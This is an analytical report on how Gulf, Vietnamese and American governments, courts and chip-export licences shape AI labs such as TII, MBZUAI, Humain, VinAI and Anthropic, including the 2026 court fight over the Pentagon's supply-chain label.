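The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia train very few AI researchers, unlike China, which trains so many that it restricts their travel. They have money, energy and land, and they import most of the other things a lab needs, including researchers, chips and, in the Emirates, commercial law. The state owns or controls their leading AI organisations, so their rulers have almost no private owners to expropriate.

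| Organisation | Who controls it | Best-known early model | Main work in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Abu Dhabi's government | Falcon (2023) | Small and Arabic models |
| G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, its chairman, with state and American investors | Jais (2023), an Arabic model built with MBZUAI | Data centres |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | Abu Dhabi's government | K2 Think (2025) | K2 Horizon, a family of open models |
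| Humain | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (51 percent) and the state oil company Aramco (49 percent) | ALLaM, an Arabic model it took over from a government agency | Data centres and business software |

Sheikh Tahnoon is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the Saudi government, chairs both Humain and the Public Investment Fund.

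### Falcon's early lead

TII published Falcon 40B in May 2023, and it soon topped a widely used ranking of open-weight models. Falcon 180B followed in September. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips that it rented from Amazon. That took about

6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations,

as much as Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, the best model of the time. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, placed Falcon 180B between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That put TII less than a year behind the leaders, so for a short time it was a near-frontier lab.

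It did not keep that position. Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, who had all worked on Falcon, co-founded the start-up Adaptive ML in Paris in 2023. In early 2024 Abu Dhabi promised $300 million for a foundation to support open models, but TII's later releases were much smaller than Falcon 180B. In October 2026 it published Falcon-Emirati, which has 7 billion parameters, according to the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026). *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents the model as one that understands the local dialect and culture. Foreign labs have little reason to build such a model, so this is a sensible use of a small budget, but TII is no longer competing with the leaders.

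### From K2 Think to K2 Horizon

MBZUAI took over the more ambitious work. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University, and in May 2025 he founded MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models. The institute has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, so it can hire people who would not move to the Gulf.

Its first widely publicised model was less impressive than it looked. In September 2025 MBZUAI and G42 (2025) announced that K2 Think, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed reasoning models 20 times larger. The developers had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B (*K2-Think*, 2025), much as Yandex did in Russia. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that some of the test questions had been in K2 Think's training data, and that in the comparison it had several attempts at each question and help from another model.

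The institute then started training its own base models. *K2-V2* (2025) describes one that its developers considered comparable to DeepSeek V3.1. In January 2026, MBZUAI (2026) announced a new version of K2 Think built on K2-V2. K2 Horizon, a family of six models, followed in September. The institute published the training data and code along with the weights, which Chinese labs rarely do, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

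The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives enough detail to estimate the cost. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, uses about 23.6 billion of them for each token and learned from 17 trillion tokens before its final stages of training. That required

6 × (23.6 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations,

or 1.7 million chip-hours, at a cost of just over $3 million on the assumptions used before. This is half the figure for Sber's GigaChat 4 and less than two-thirds of the figure for Falcon 180B. K2 Horizon has a more efficient design, so it is a far better model than Falcon. But GPT-4 took about five times as much computing as Falcon 180B, while Grok 4 took about 200 times as much as K2 Horizon. By this measure, the Emirates have fallen much further behind in scale since 2023.

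K2 Horizon is still good for its cost. It came first or second on most coding and agent tests against four other open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but was weaker at expert-level science. In July, the US evaluator CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American leaders. K2 Horizon came out more than a month later, so it probably trails them by at least seven months, even on coding and agent tasks.

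Independent scores suggest a larger gap. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 47 points at its launch, 30 more than its predecessor. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored Claude Opus 5 at 61 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 57. K2 Horizon's score later fell to 31 (Artificial Analysis, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*), probably because Artificial Analysis introduced a harder index in October. If so, it trailed the best Chinese model by 15 points and the best American model by 27 that month. But the median for large open-weight models was only 18, so K2 Horizon is well above average for its class and almost a near-frontier model.

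### What a common-law zone protects

Unlike a state-owned lab, foreign investors, lenders and start-up founders in the Emirates need courts to protect them from the state. The country offers them law borrowed from England. In 2004 the federation changed its constitution to allow financial zones exempt from its civil and commercial law. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) modelled its own laws on English law. Abu Dhabi Global Market, which opened in 2015, applies English common law directly. Both zones have their own courts, which work in English and employ senior judges from Britain and other common-law countries.

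A foreign fund that buys shares in an AI company registered in one of these zones can therefore sue there if the founder cheats it. A bank can enforce a loan there, and local courts outside the zone are supposed to carry out the judgment. Registering in the zone is more convenient than using a Cayman Islands parent company because the court is in the same country as the business.

The zones offer much less protection against the state. Federal criminal law applies inside them, including broad laws on national security and online speech. A foreign researcher needs a residence visa, which the government can cancel. Little stops the rulers who created the zones from changing them. In September 2021, Dubai's ruler abolished the institution behind the DIFC's joint arbitration centre with the London Court of International Arbitration, without warning the lawyers whose contracts named it. Dubai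 later let the London court finish existing cases, and nobody lost a company.

Foreign owners' best safeguard is the rulers' own interest. About nine in ten of the Emirates' residents are foreigners, and Dubai in particular depends on trade, property and finance. Seizing one prominent foreign company could frighten away thousands of others. In Olson's terms, the rulers have an encompassing interest in leaving foreign owners alone, and that interest has lasted for more than 20 years.

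### The Ritz-Carlton detentions

On 4 November 2017, the Saudi authorities began detaining princes, ministers and businessmen, including some of the country's richest citizens. They held many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The detainees included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, an early investor in several American technology companies, and Waleed al-Ibrahim, who controlled MBC, the Arab world's largest private broadcaster.

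In January 2018 the attorney general said that he had summoned 381 people, some only as witnesses, and that settlements had brought the state more than 400 billion riyals ($106 billion) in cash, property and shares. He did not publish the evidence or the terms. The New York Times reported that guards had physically abused some detainees, which the government denied. The state ended up with a majority stake in MBC, which the Public Investment Fund later bought.

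The government called this the recovery of stolen money, and corruption was common enough for that to be true in some cases. But without trials, an owner who had acquired his wealth honestly had no way to prove it. The attorney general's total, if not exaggerated, would have paid for about 17 of the $6 billion data centres described earlier. A common-law zone would not have helped the detainees much, because the state arrested them, and criminal law applies even in the Emirati zones.

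The arrests' effect on investment is hard to isolate. The UN's trade agency recorded a fall in foreign direct investment from $7.5 billion in 2016 to $1.4 billion in 2017, but the arrests began only in November 2017. Saudi owners also kept investing in technology. Alwaleed's company later put about $800 million into Elon Musk's xAI in California. He might have invested there even without the arrests, since Saudi Arabia had no comparable lab.

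### How Belarus's technology zone came apart

The Gulf zones have not yet faced a serious political crisis at home. Belarus is an example of how such a crisis can affect a special legal zone. Its High-Tech Park, founded in 2005, gives companies special legal status wherever in the country they work. In December 2017 President Alexander Lukashenko signed Decree No. 8, which guaranteed the park's privileges until 2049. Member companies paid no profit tax, and their staff paid 9 percent income tax instead of 13. The decree also introduced tools from English and American business law, such as convertible loans and share options, but it did not create separate courts.

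The park grew from about 190 member companies in 2017 to over 1,000 in 2021, and its exports rose from $1 billion in 2017 to $2.7 billion in 2020. Even a ruler with nearly unlimited power could evidently attract software companies by promising them low taxes and familiar contracts.

Lukashenko claimed victory in the August 2020 election, and his police beat and jailed thousands of protesters. Valery Tsepkalo, who had founded the park, had tried to run against him and fled abroad. When Mikita Mikado, the chief executive of the software company PandaDoc, offered to help police officers who resigned, the authorities raided its Minsk office and arrested four employees. PandaDoc moved its staff out of the country. From 2021 the government also charged the park's workers the ordinary 13 percent income tax, although three years earlier it had promised tax breaks for more than thirty years.

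Exports nevertheless grew again in 2021, to about $3.2 billion. They fell sharply after Russia used Belarus as a base for invading Ukraine in February 2022. Foreign clients asked suppliers to move, and sanctions made payments difficult. The games company Wargaming gave up its business in Belarus that spring, including a large studio in Minsk. By 2023 the park's exports had fallen by more than a third.

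These figures do not fully separate the effects of repression from those of war, because companies need time to move and many had started leaving before the invasion. But they suggest that fear alone did not empty the park at once. Software companies could also move their people and code to Poland or Lithuania, which limited what Lukashenko could take from them. The owner of a Gulf data centre cannot move it abroad in the same way.

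The Emirati zones offer stronger protection than the park did, because they have real courts and their rulers depend more on foreign business. But both depend on the ruler believing that he gains more by keeping his promise than by breaking it. Lukashenko stopped believing that when he thought he might lose power, and the Emirati ruling families have not had to choose between their promise and their hold on power.

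### American permission

The Emirates can change their own laws but cannot make advanced AI chips. Since October 2023 American companies have needed a licence to ship them to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, largely because American officials feared that the chips would end up in China. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and give up its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board.

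In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a much larger project. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the Emirates promised to protect the chips from diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

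Actual licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 does the work of two and a half H100s, either company could attempt a 2025-scale model by using its whole allowance. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about five and a half months.

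Dependence on licences brings back the hold-up problem, with the American government in the ruler's place. Once Abu Dhabi has paid for buildings and power lines, Washington can refuse the next generation of chips or demand more for them. American companies run the opposite risk, because their chips are in the UAE, where the government could seize them. Each side has a reason to keep to the deal, since seized chips soon become outdated and only American companies can replace them. The arrangement limits whom the Gulf can serve, because the US rule of November 2026 also covers data centres there that serve Chinese companies.

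### Stargate UAE and the war with Iran

G42 is building the 1-gigawatt data centre, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that workers had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts by 8 December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that G42's data-centre company was only starting to commission them, so Stargate may narrowly miss its target of operating in 2026.

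War has threatened Gulf data centres more directly than courts or licences have. Iran retaliated against its Gulf neighbours after the United States and Israel attacked it in early 2026. In March Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran also named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Emirates decided to replace the ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites.

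Because the chips are dispersed, the Gulf is a better place to serve models than to train the biggest ones, unless the sites have very fast connections. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so it is easiest at one site, while answering users' requests is much simpler to spread out.

The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in September that state-backed companies had kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect their workers, and that Humain said its plans for more than 6 gigawatts were on schedule. A private investor might have waited for peace, but a ruler who wants an economy less dependent on oil can accept the risk and carry on. Kiselev's argument leaves out this advantage of state capital.

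### Does authoritarian government help?

The legal scholar Angela Zhang made a broader case for that advantage in Project Syndicate in September 2024, arguing that abundant money and cheap electricity only partly explain AI's progress in China and the Emirates. Their governments also buy surveillance technology, enforce copyright loosely and give companies access to data that Western privacy law would protect. Emirati companies, for example, have trained models on anonymised hospital records. The state can direct its funds and agencies towards one goal, and the public is more enthusiastic about AI. She concluded that a democracy could not copy the Emirates' approach.

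Her argument is strongest for surveillance and medicine. But the results of Beraja and his colleagues suggest that the benefit may come simply from large government purchases, which democracies also make.

The data behind Emirati language models fit her argument poorly. TII built Falcon mainly on text from the public web. K2 Horizon is a better test because the institute published what it used. *K2-Horizon* lists 21.6 terabytes of data, of which 5.3 terabytes are web and question-answering text. Most of the rest is mathematics, code and reasoning exercises, much of it generated by other models. None of the listed datasets is a store of hospital or police records, so the Emirati labs' strongest general-purpose model did not visibly depend on any special access they have.

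Loose copyright enforcement is not much of an advantage either. American labs trained on copyrighted work first and argued about it in court later, and even Anthropic's settlement with authors is small compared with what it spends on computing. The Emirates already needed American licences for chips when Zhang wrote that their access was unrestricted. As evidence of public enthusiasm, she cites a 2022 Ipsos survey that ranked China and Saudi Arabia as the most optimistic countries about AI. Some respondents there may hesitate to criticise a government priority, though people in fast-growing countries may simply have more reason for optimism.

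Her point about coordination is stronger. Abu Dhabi's rulers could approve a 5-gigawatt campus, find the land and electricity for it and negotiate with Washington without facing voters or residents' lawsuits. That authority has been most useful for building data centres. It did not keep Falcon's researchers in Abu Dhabi or make K2 Horizon as good as Kimi K3.

### Landlords, investors and one serious lab

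The Gulf spends mostly on hosting other companies' labs and buying stakes in them. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a future export (EconoTimes, 2026, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, funds and energy companies, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining OpenAI's next financing round, of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

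Humain focuses even more on hosting. Its partners include Nvidia, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and xAI (Arab News' *From launch to IPO*, 2026), and its products include a chatbot built on ALLaM. In August, Humain and the American chipmaker AMD began selling small computing systems to Saudi companies (Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access*, 2026). Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. That is more than Aramco's cash contribution to Humain this year, which is $2.6 billion (Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026).

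Abdel Azim also reports a target of 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. At the earlier estimate of $6 billion for 200 megawatts, these would cost around $90 billion. Aramco's cash, the $2.5 billion that Humain wants to raise from investors and the $667 million of infrastructure financing in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) add up to $5.8 billion, about 6 percent of the cost. Customers will have to pay for most of the rest, which ties Humain to companies that already have leading models.

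The Emirates have one serious lab. MBZUAI (2026) calls K2 Horizon the largest fully open model release in history, and its developers trained it from scratch with methods that others can check. But they used so little computing power that, under the same assumptions, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could complete the main training in about half a day. The buildings are large enough for a training run like Grok 4's, but Abu Dhabi has built them for OpenAI to use.

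Renting out computing capacity may be the better business. OpenAI brings hundreds of millions of users, whereas K2 Horizon is free to download and would need to win customers from stronger models. A university also cannot offer researchers the shares that made early employees of OpenAI and Anthropic rich. Abu Dhabi could pay higher salaries to compensate and reserve a building for its own lab, but it would still need an American licence for the chips. Washington may be less willing to grant one for a lab that competes with OpenAI than for a data centre that OpenAI rents.

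## Two comparison cases: Vietnam's VinAI and Anthropic's dispute with the US government

Vietnam has the opposite problem from the Gulf states, because it produces many good mathematicians and engineers but has far less money to spend on them. A single party rules the country and controls its courts, as in China. The economy grew by about 7 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Vietnam faces nothing like the sanctions on Russia and Iran, so its best-known AI lab can help show how weak courts affect companies that sanctions are not also holding back.

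### VinAI's research

Vingroup, Vietnam's largest private conglomerate, grew rich on property before it moved into cars, schools and hospitals. In 2019 it founded VinAI, a research lab in Hanoi, under Bui Hai Hung, who had returned from Google DeepMind in California. VinAI's researchers regularly published at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences. They also wrote software for Vingroup's carmaker, VinFast, including a system that monitors drivers for signs of drowsiness. New graduates could spend up to two years training at the lab, and many then left for doctorates abroad.

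In 2020 VinAI published PhoBERT, a model for analysing Vietnamese text. PhoGPT, which writes Vietnamese, followed in 2023. It had 3.7 billion parameters, and its training text came to 102 billion tokens, so one pass through that text took about

6 × (3.7 × 10⁹) × (102 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ operations.

Under the earlier assumptions, that would cost little more than $3,000. Sber's GigaChat 4 took over 2,000 times as much computing. VinAI was a good research lab, but it never tried to train a leading general-purpose model.

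### Why Vingroup sold

In December 2024 Nvidia bought VinBrain, a Vingroup company that uses AI to read medical scans (The Exchange Asia, *Qualcomm Acquires MovianAI, Vietnam’s GenAI Unit Under Vingroup*). The month before, Vingroup had moved VinAI's generative AI team into a new company, Movian AI. *Qualcomm acquires Vingroup’s AI subsidiary Movian AI* (Viet Hung, 2025) reports that Vingroup then sold its entire 65 percent stake in Movian AI to the American chipmaker Qualcomm. Bui joined Qualcomm as part of the deal. The companies did not disclose the price of either acquisition.

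Vingroup's motives must partly be inferred, but its other spending is a strong clue. VinFast lost about $2.4 billion in 2023 and $3.2 billion in 2024. In November 2024, the month Movian AI was founded, Vingroup's chairman, Pham Nhat Vuong, promised VinFast about $2 billion of his own money, and the group offered to lend it up to $1.4 billion more.

The sales can't have reduced the group's debts much, since even $100 million would have covered only 11 days of VinFast's losses in 2024. More likely, Vingroup sold because it wanted to stop paying for research that earned little while its car business needed so much money. Vingroup stayed in technology, and The Jerusalem Post's *Qualcomm supercharges AI arsenal with Movian AI acquisition* lists its other companies at the time, including a data and language-model business and two robot makers.

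VinFast's losses over those two years totalled $5.6 billion, nearly the price of the $6 billion data centre described earlier. So Vuong could raise money on that scale, and he was willing to spend it on factories that the Vietnamese state could seize. He may have felt safe because the government wanted a national carmaker, which would be a case of selective protection. Either way, fear of expropriation does not explain why he chose cars over AI.

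The small home market explains it better. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription is about 0.3 percent of average income per head in the United States. The same share of income in Vietnam is roughly $1.10 a month. If 5 million Vietnamese paid that much, a lab would earn $66 million a year, less than a tenth of the cost of renting the chips for one training run like Grok 4's. A Vietnamese lab could sell abroad, as MiniMax does, but it would have to compete with American and Chinese models from the start.

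There is little sign that politics forced the sales. Vietnam did have a reason to please Washington. Its trade surplus with the United States had reached $123.5 billion, and Donald Trump announced a 46 percent tariff on Vietnamese goods the day after the Qualcomm deal. But Vingroup had separated the business more than four months earlier.

Vietnam's leaders have welcomed the buyer, Qualcomm, unlike Beijing, which made Meta give up Manus. *Mua công ty của Vingroup* (Minh Hằng, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Qualcomm's chief executive told To Lam, the Communist Party's general secretary, that the company aimed to make Vietnam its third-largest AI research centre. *Qualcomm hướng tới xây dựng Việt Nam thành trung tâm R&D AI* (Hà Lê, 2026) adds that To Lam asked for more technology transfer to Vietnamese firms. Researchers can therefore do advanced work without leaving Hanoi, although an American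 company decides what they work on and owns the results.

Weak courts may still have played a part, for example by discouraging foreign funds from backing VinAI as a standalone company. But Vietnam's economy is less than a quarter the size of Russia's and about a fortieth the size of China's, so the country would probably lack a frontier lab even with strong courts.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

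The United States has the money, chips and customers that Vietnam lacks. In 2026 the US government tried to punish Anthropic, one of the country's leading labs, which tested how well American courts protect an AI company when the president turns against it.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing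 law. The department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two threats he made there that are hard to reconcile. Hegseth said he might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that could help an enemy sabotage military systems. He said he might instead declare Claude essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

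Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Taken literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which hold Pentagon contracts and provide much of Anthropic's computing power, so the government could have crippled the lab without seizing any chips.

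More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they stayed in force.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

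| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A power over suppliers to sensitive defence systems, which Congress created in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |
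| Practical effect | Blocks the wider bans on agencies and contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo suggesting that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during military operations. In court, the government backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also pointed out that two days after writing the memo, its author had emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

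The Washington court deferred much more to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that an unpredictable model from a supplier the government did not trust could be risky enough (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach.

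The government has a reasonable argument about its own purchases. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. An army cannot easily plan operations around software whose maker might object to the next mission. That concern justifies buying from someone else, which Lin's ruling expressly allows, but not telling a contractor to stop using Claude for its payroll.

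On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would agree to, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its work, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business.

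### What Yandex, Ant and Manus could not do

| Company | What the government did | What the owners could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex | Required a sale at a large discount | Negotiate the terms; Dutch courts could not protect the Russian business |
| Ant | Stopped its share sale and restructured it | Comply, or appeal to courts that the party controls |
| Manus | Ordered the reversal of its sale to Meta | Negotiate how to comply; the order was final |
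| Anthropic | Banned agencies and contractors from using it | Sue in two courts, see the government's evidence and appeal |

Anthropic won its first court order 17 days after suing, before most of the damage was done. It also learned why the government had acted, whereas Manus and Meta got a single sentence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, kept criticising the Pentagon's demands and ran the company throughout the dispute. Jack Ma disappeared from public view after criticising Chinese regulators, and Manus's founder could not leave China.

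Outsiders could support Anthropic without obvious danger to themselves. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google, and only one brief supporting the government. Anthropic still lost in Washington, but rulers find it harder to isolate a company when its competitors' employees can publicly support it.

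The comparison makes American courts look somewhat better than they are, because Washington never tried to take Anthropic's shares. TikTok is a closer match for Yandex and Manus. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the American business or see the app banned. ByteDance challenged the law up to the Supreme Court and lost in January 2025. Vice President JD Vance later valued the business at about $14 billion, much less than many analysts had expected. If the analysts were right, ByteDance too was forced to sell at a discount, although it got a public hearing and kept a minority stake.

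Anthropic did not depend on judges alone. In April, White House officials discussed working with it on Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic had restricted access to it. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos around then. The government had reason not to ruin a company whose technology it wanted, just as Beijing has reason to protect Alibaba's chip designers. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration still divided over the company in September.

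### Is American protection weakening?

The Washington ruling worries companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the judges had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA and Anthropic both have an interest in a narrow reading of the law, but lawyers at the firm Blank Rome are also advising contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many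 contractors do so out of caution, the Pentagon will get some of what Lin forbade it to order.

The two sets of measures differ greatly for investors. In the earlier data-centre example, the owner needs 11 back and expects 15. If the government stops buying and revenue falls by a tenth, the owner still gets 13.5, so the investment pays even if a dispute is certain. A ban that cut the lab off from its cloud suppliers could leave the owner with nothing, so even a small annual risk of one would matter. American protection against such a ban is still strong, but only because a court stepped in.

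The government has been taking more control elsewhere too. In August 2025, two weeks after Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker in exchange for grants it had mostly already promised. In June 2026, Trump raised the idea of public stakes in leading AI labs.

### Would Washington nationalise a lab?

The case for nationalising AI labs rests mainly on security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read 2024 essay that the government would be running an advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028, because start-ups could not protect the technology from foreign spies. Senator Marsha Blackburn has circulated a draft bill that mentions possible nationalisation in connection with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

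The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the government is more likely to gain control gradually than through an outright takeover. It would first require information about new models and large computing clusters. It could then restrict who may use the most dangerous models, and later direct some of a lab's computing power to military work while the lab remained privately owned. A takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis struck, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a model that made biological weapons much easier to build.

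Some of this has already begun. An executive order in June 2026 rejected compulsory licences for new models but invited labs to give the government access 30 days before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was too limited to justify such broad restrictions. The article's main criticism is that nobody had clearly settled who was entitled to decide.

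An outright takeover would face serious legal obstacles. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and investors already valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A takeover that Congress authorised and the government paid for in full would not be expropriation as defined here. Investors could therefore accept that risk, although researchers might not want to work for the new owner.

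Gradual control is harder to challenge, because the government may not have to compensate an owner for delaying a product. Yet delays are damaging in AI. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind, holding back a new American model for three months uses up half its lead.

According to the same article, China will probably also avoid seizing its labs outright. Beijing can already steer them without owning them, and a takeover could drive away their researchers. Researchers at American labs can leave more easily, so Washington has at least as much to lose. It could also lose foreign customers, since a company in Europe or India that fears sudden US restrictions on an American model can download a Chinese one instead.
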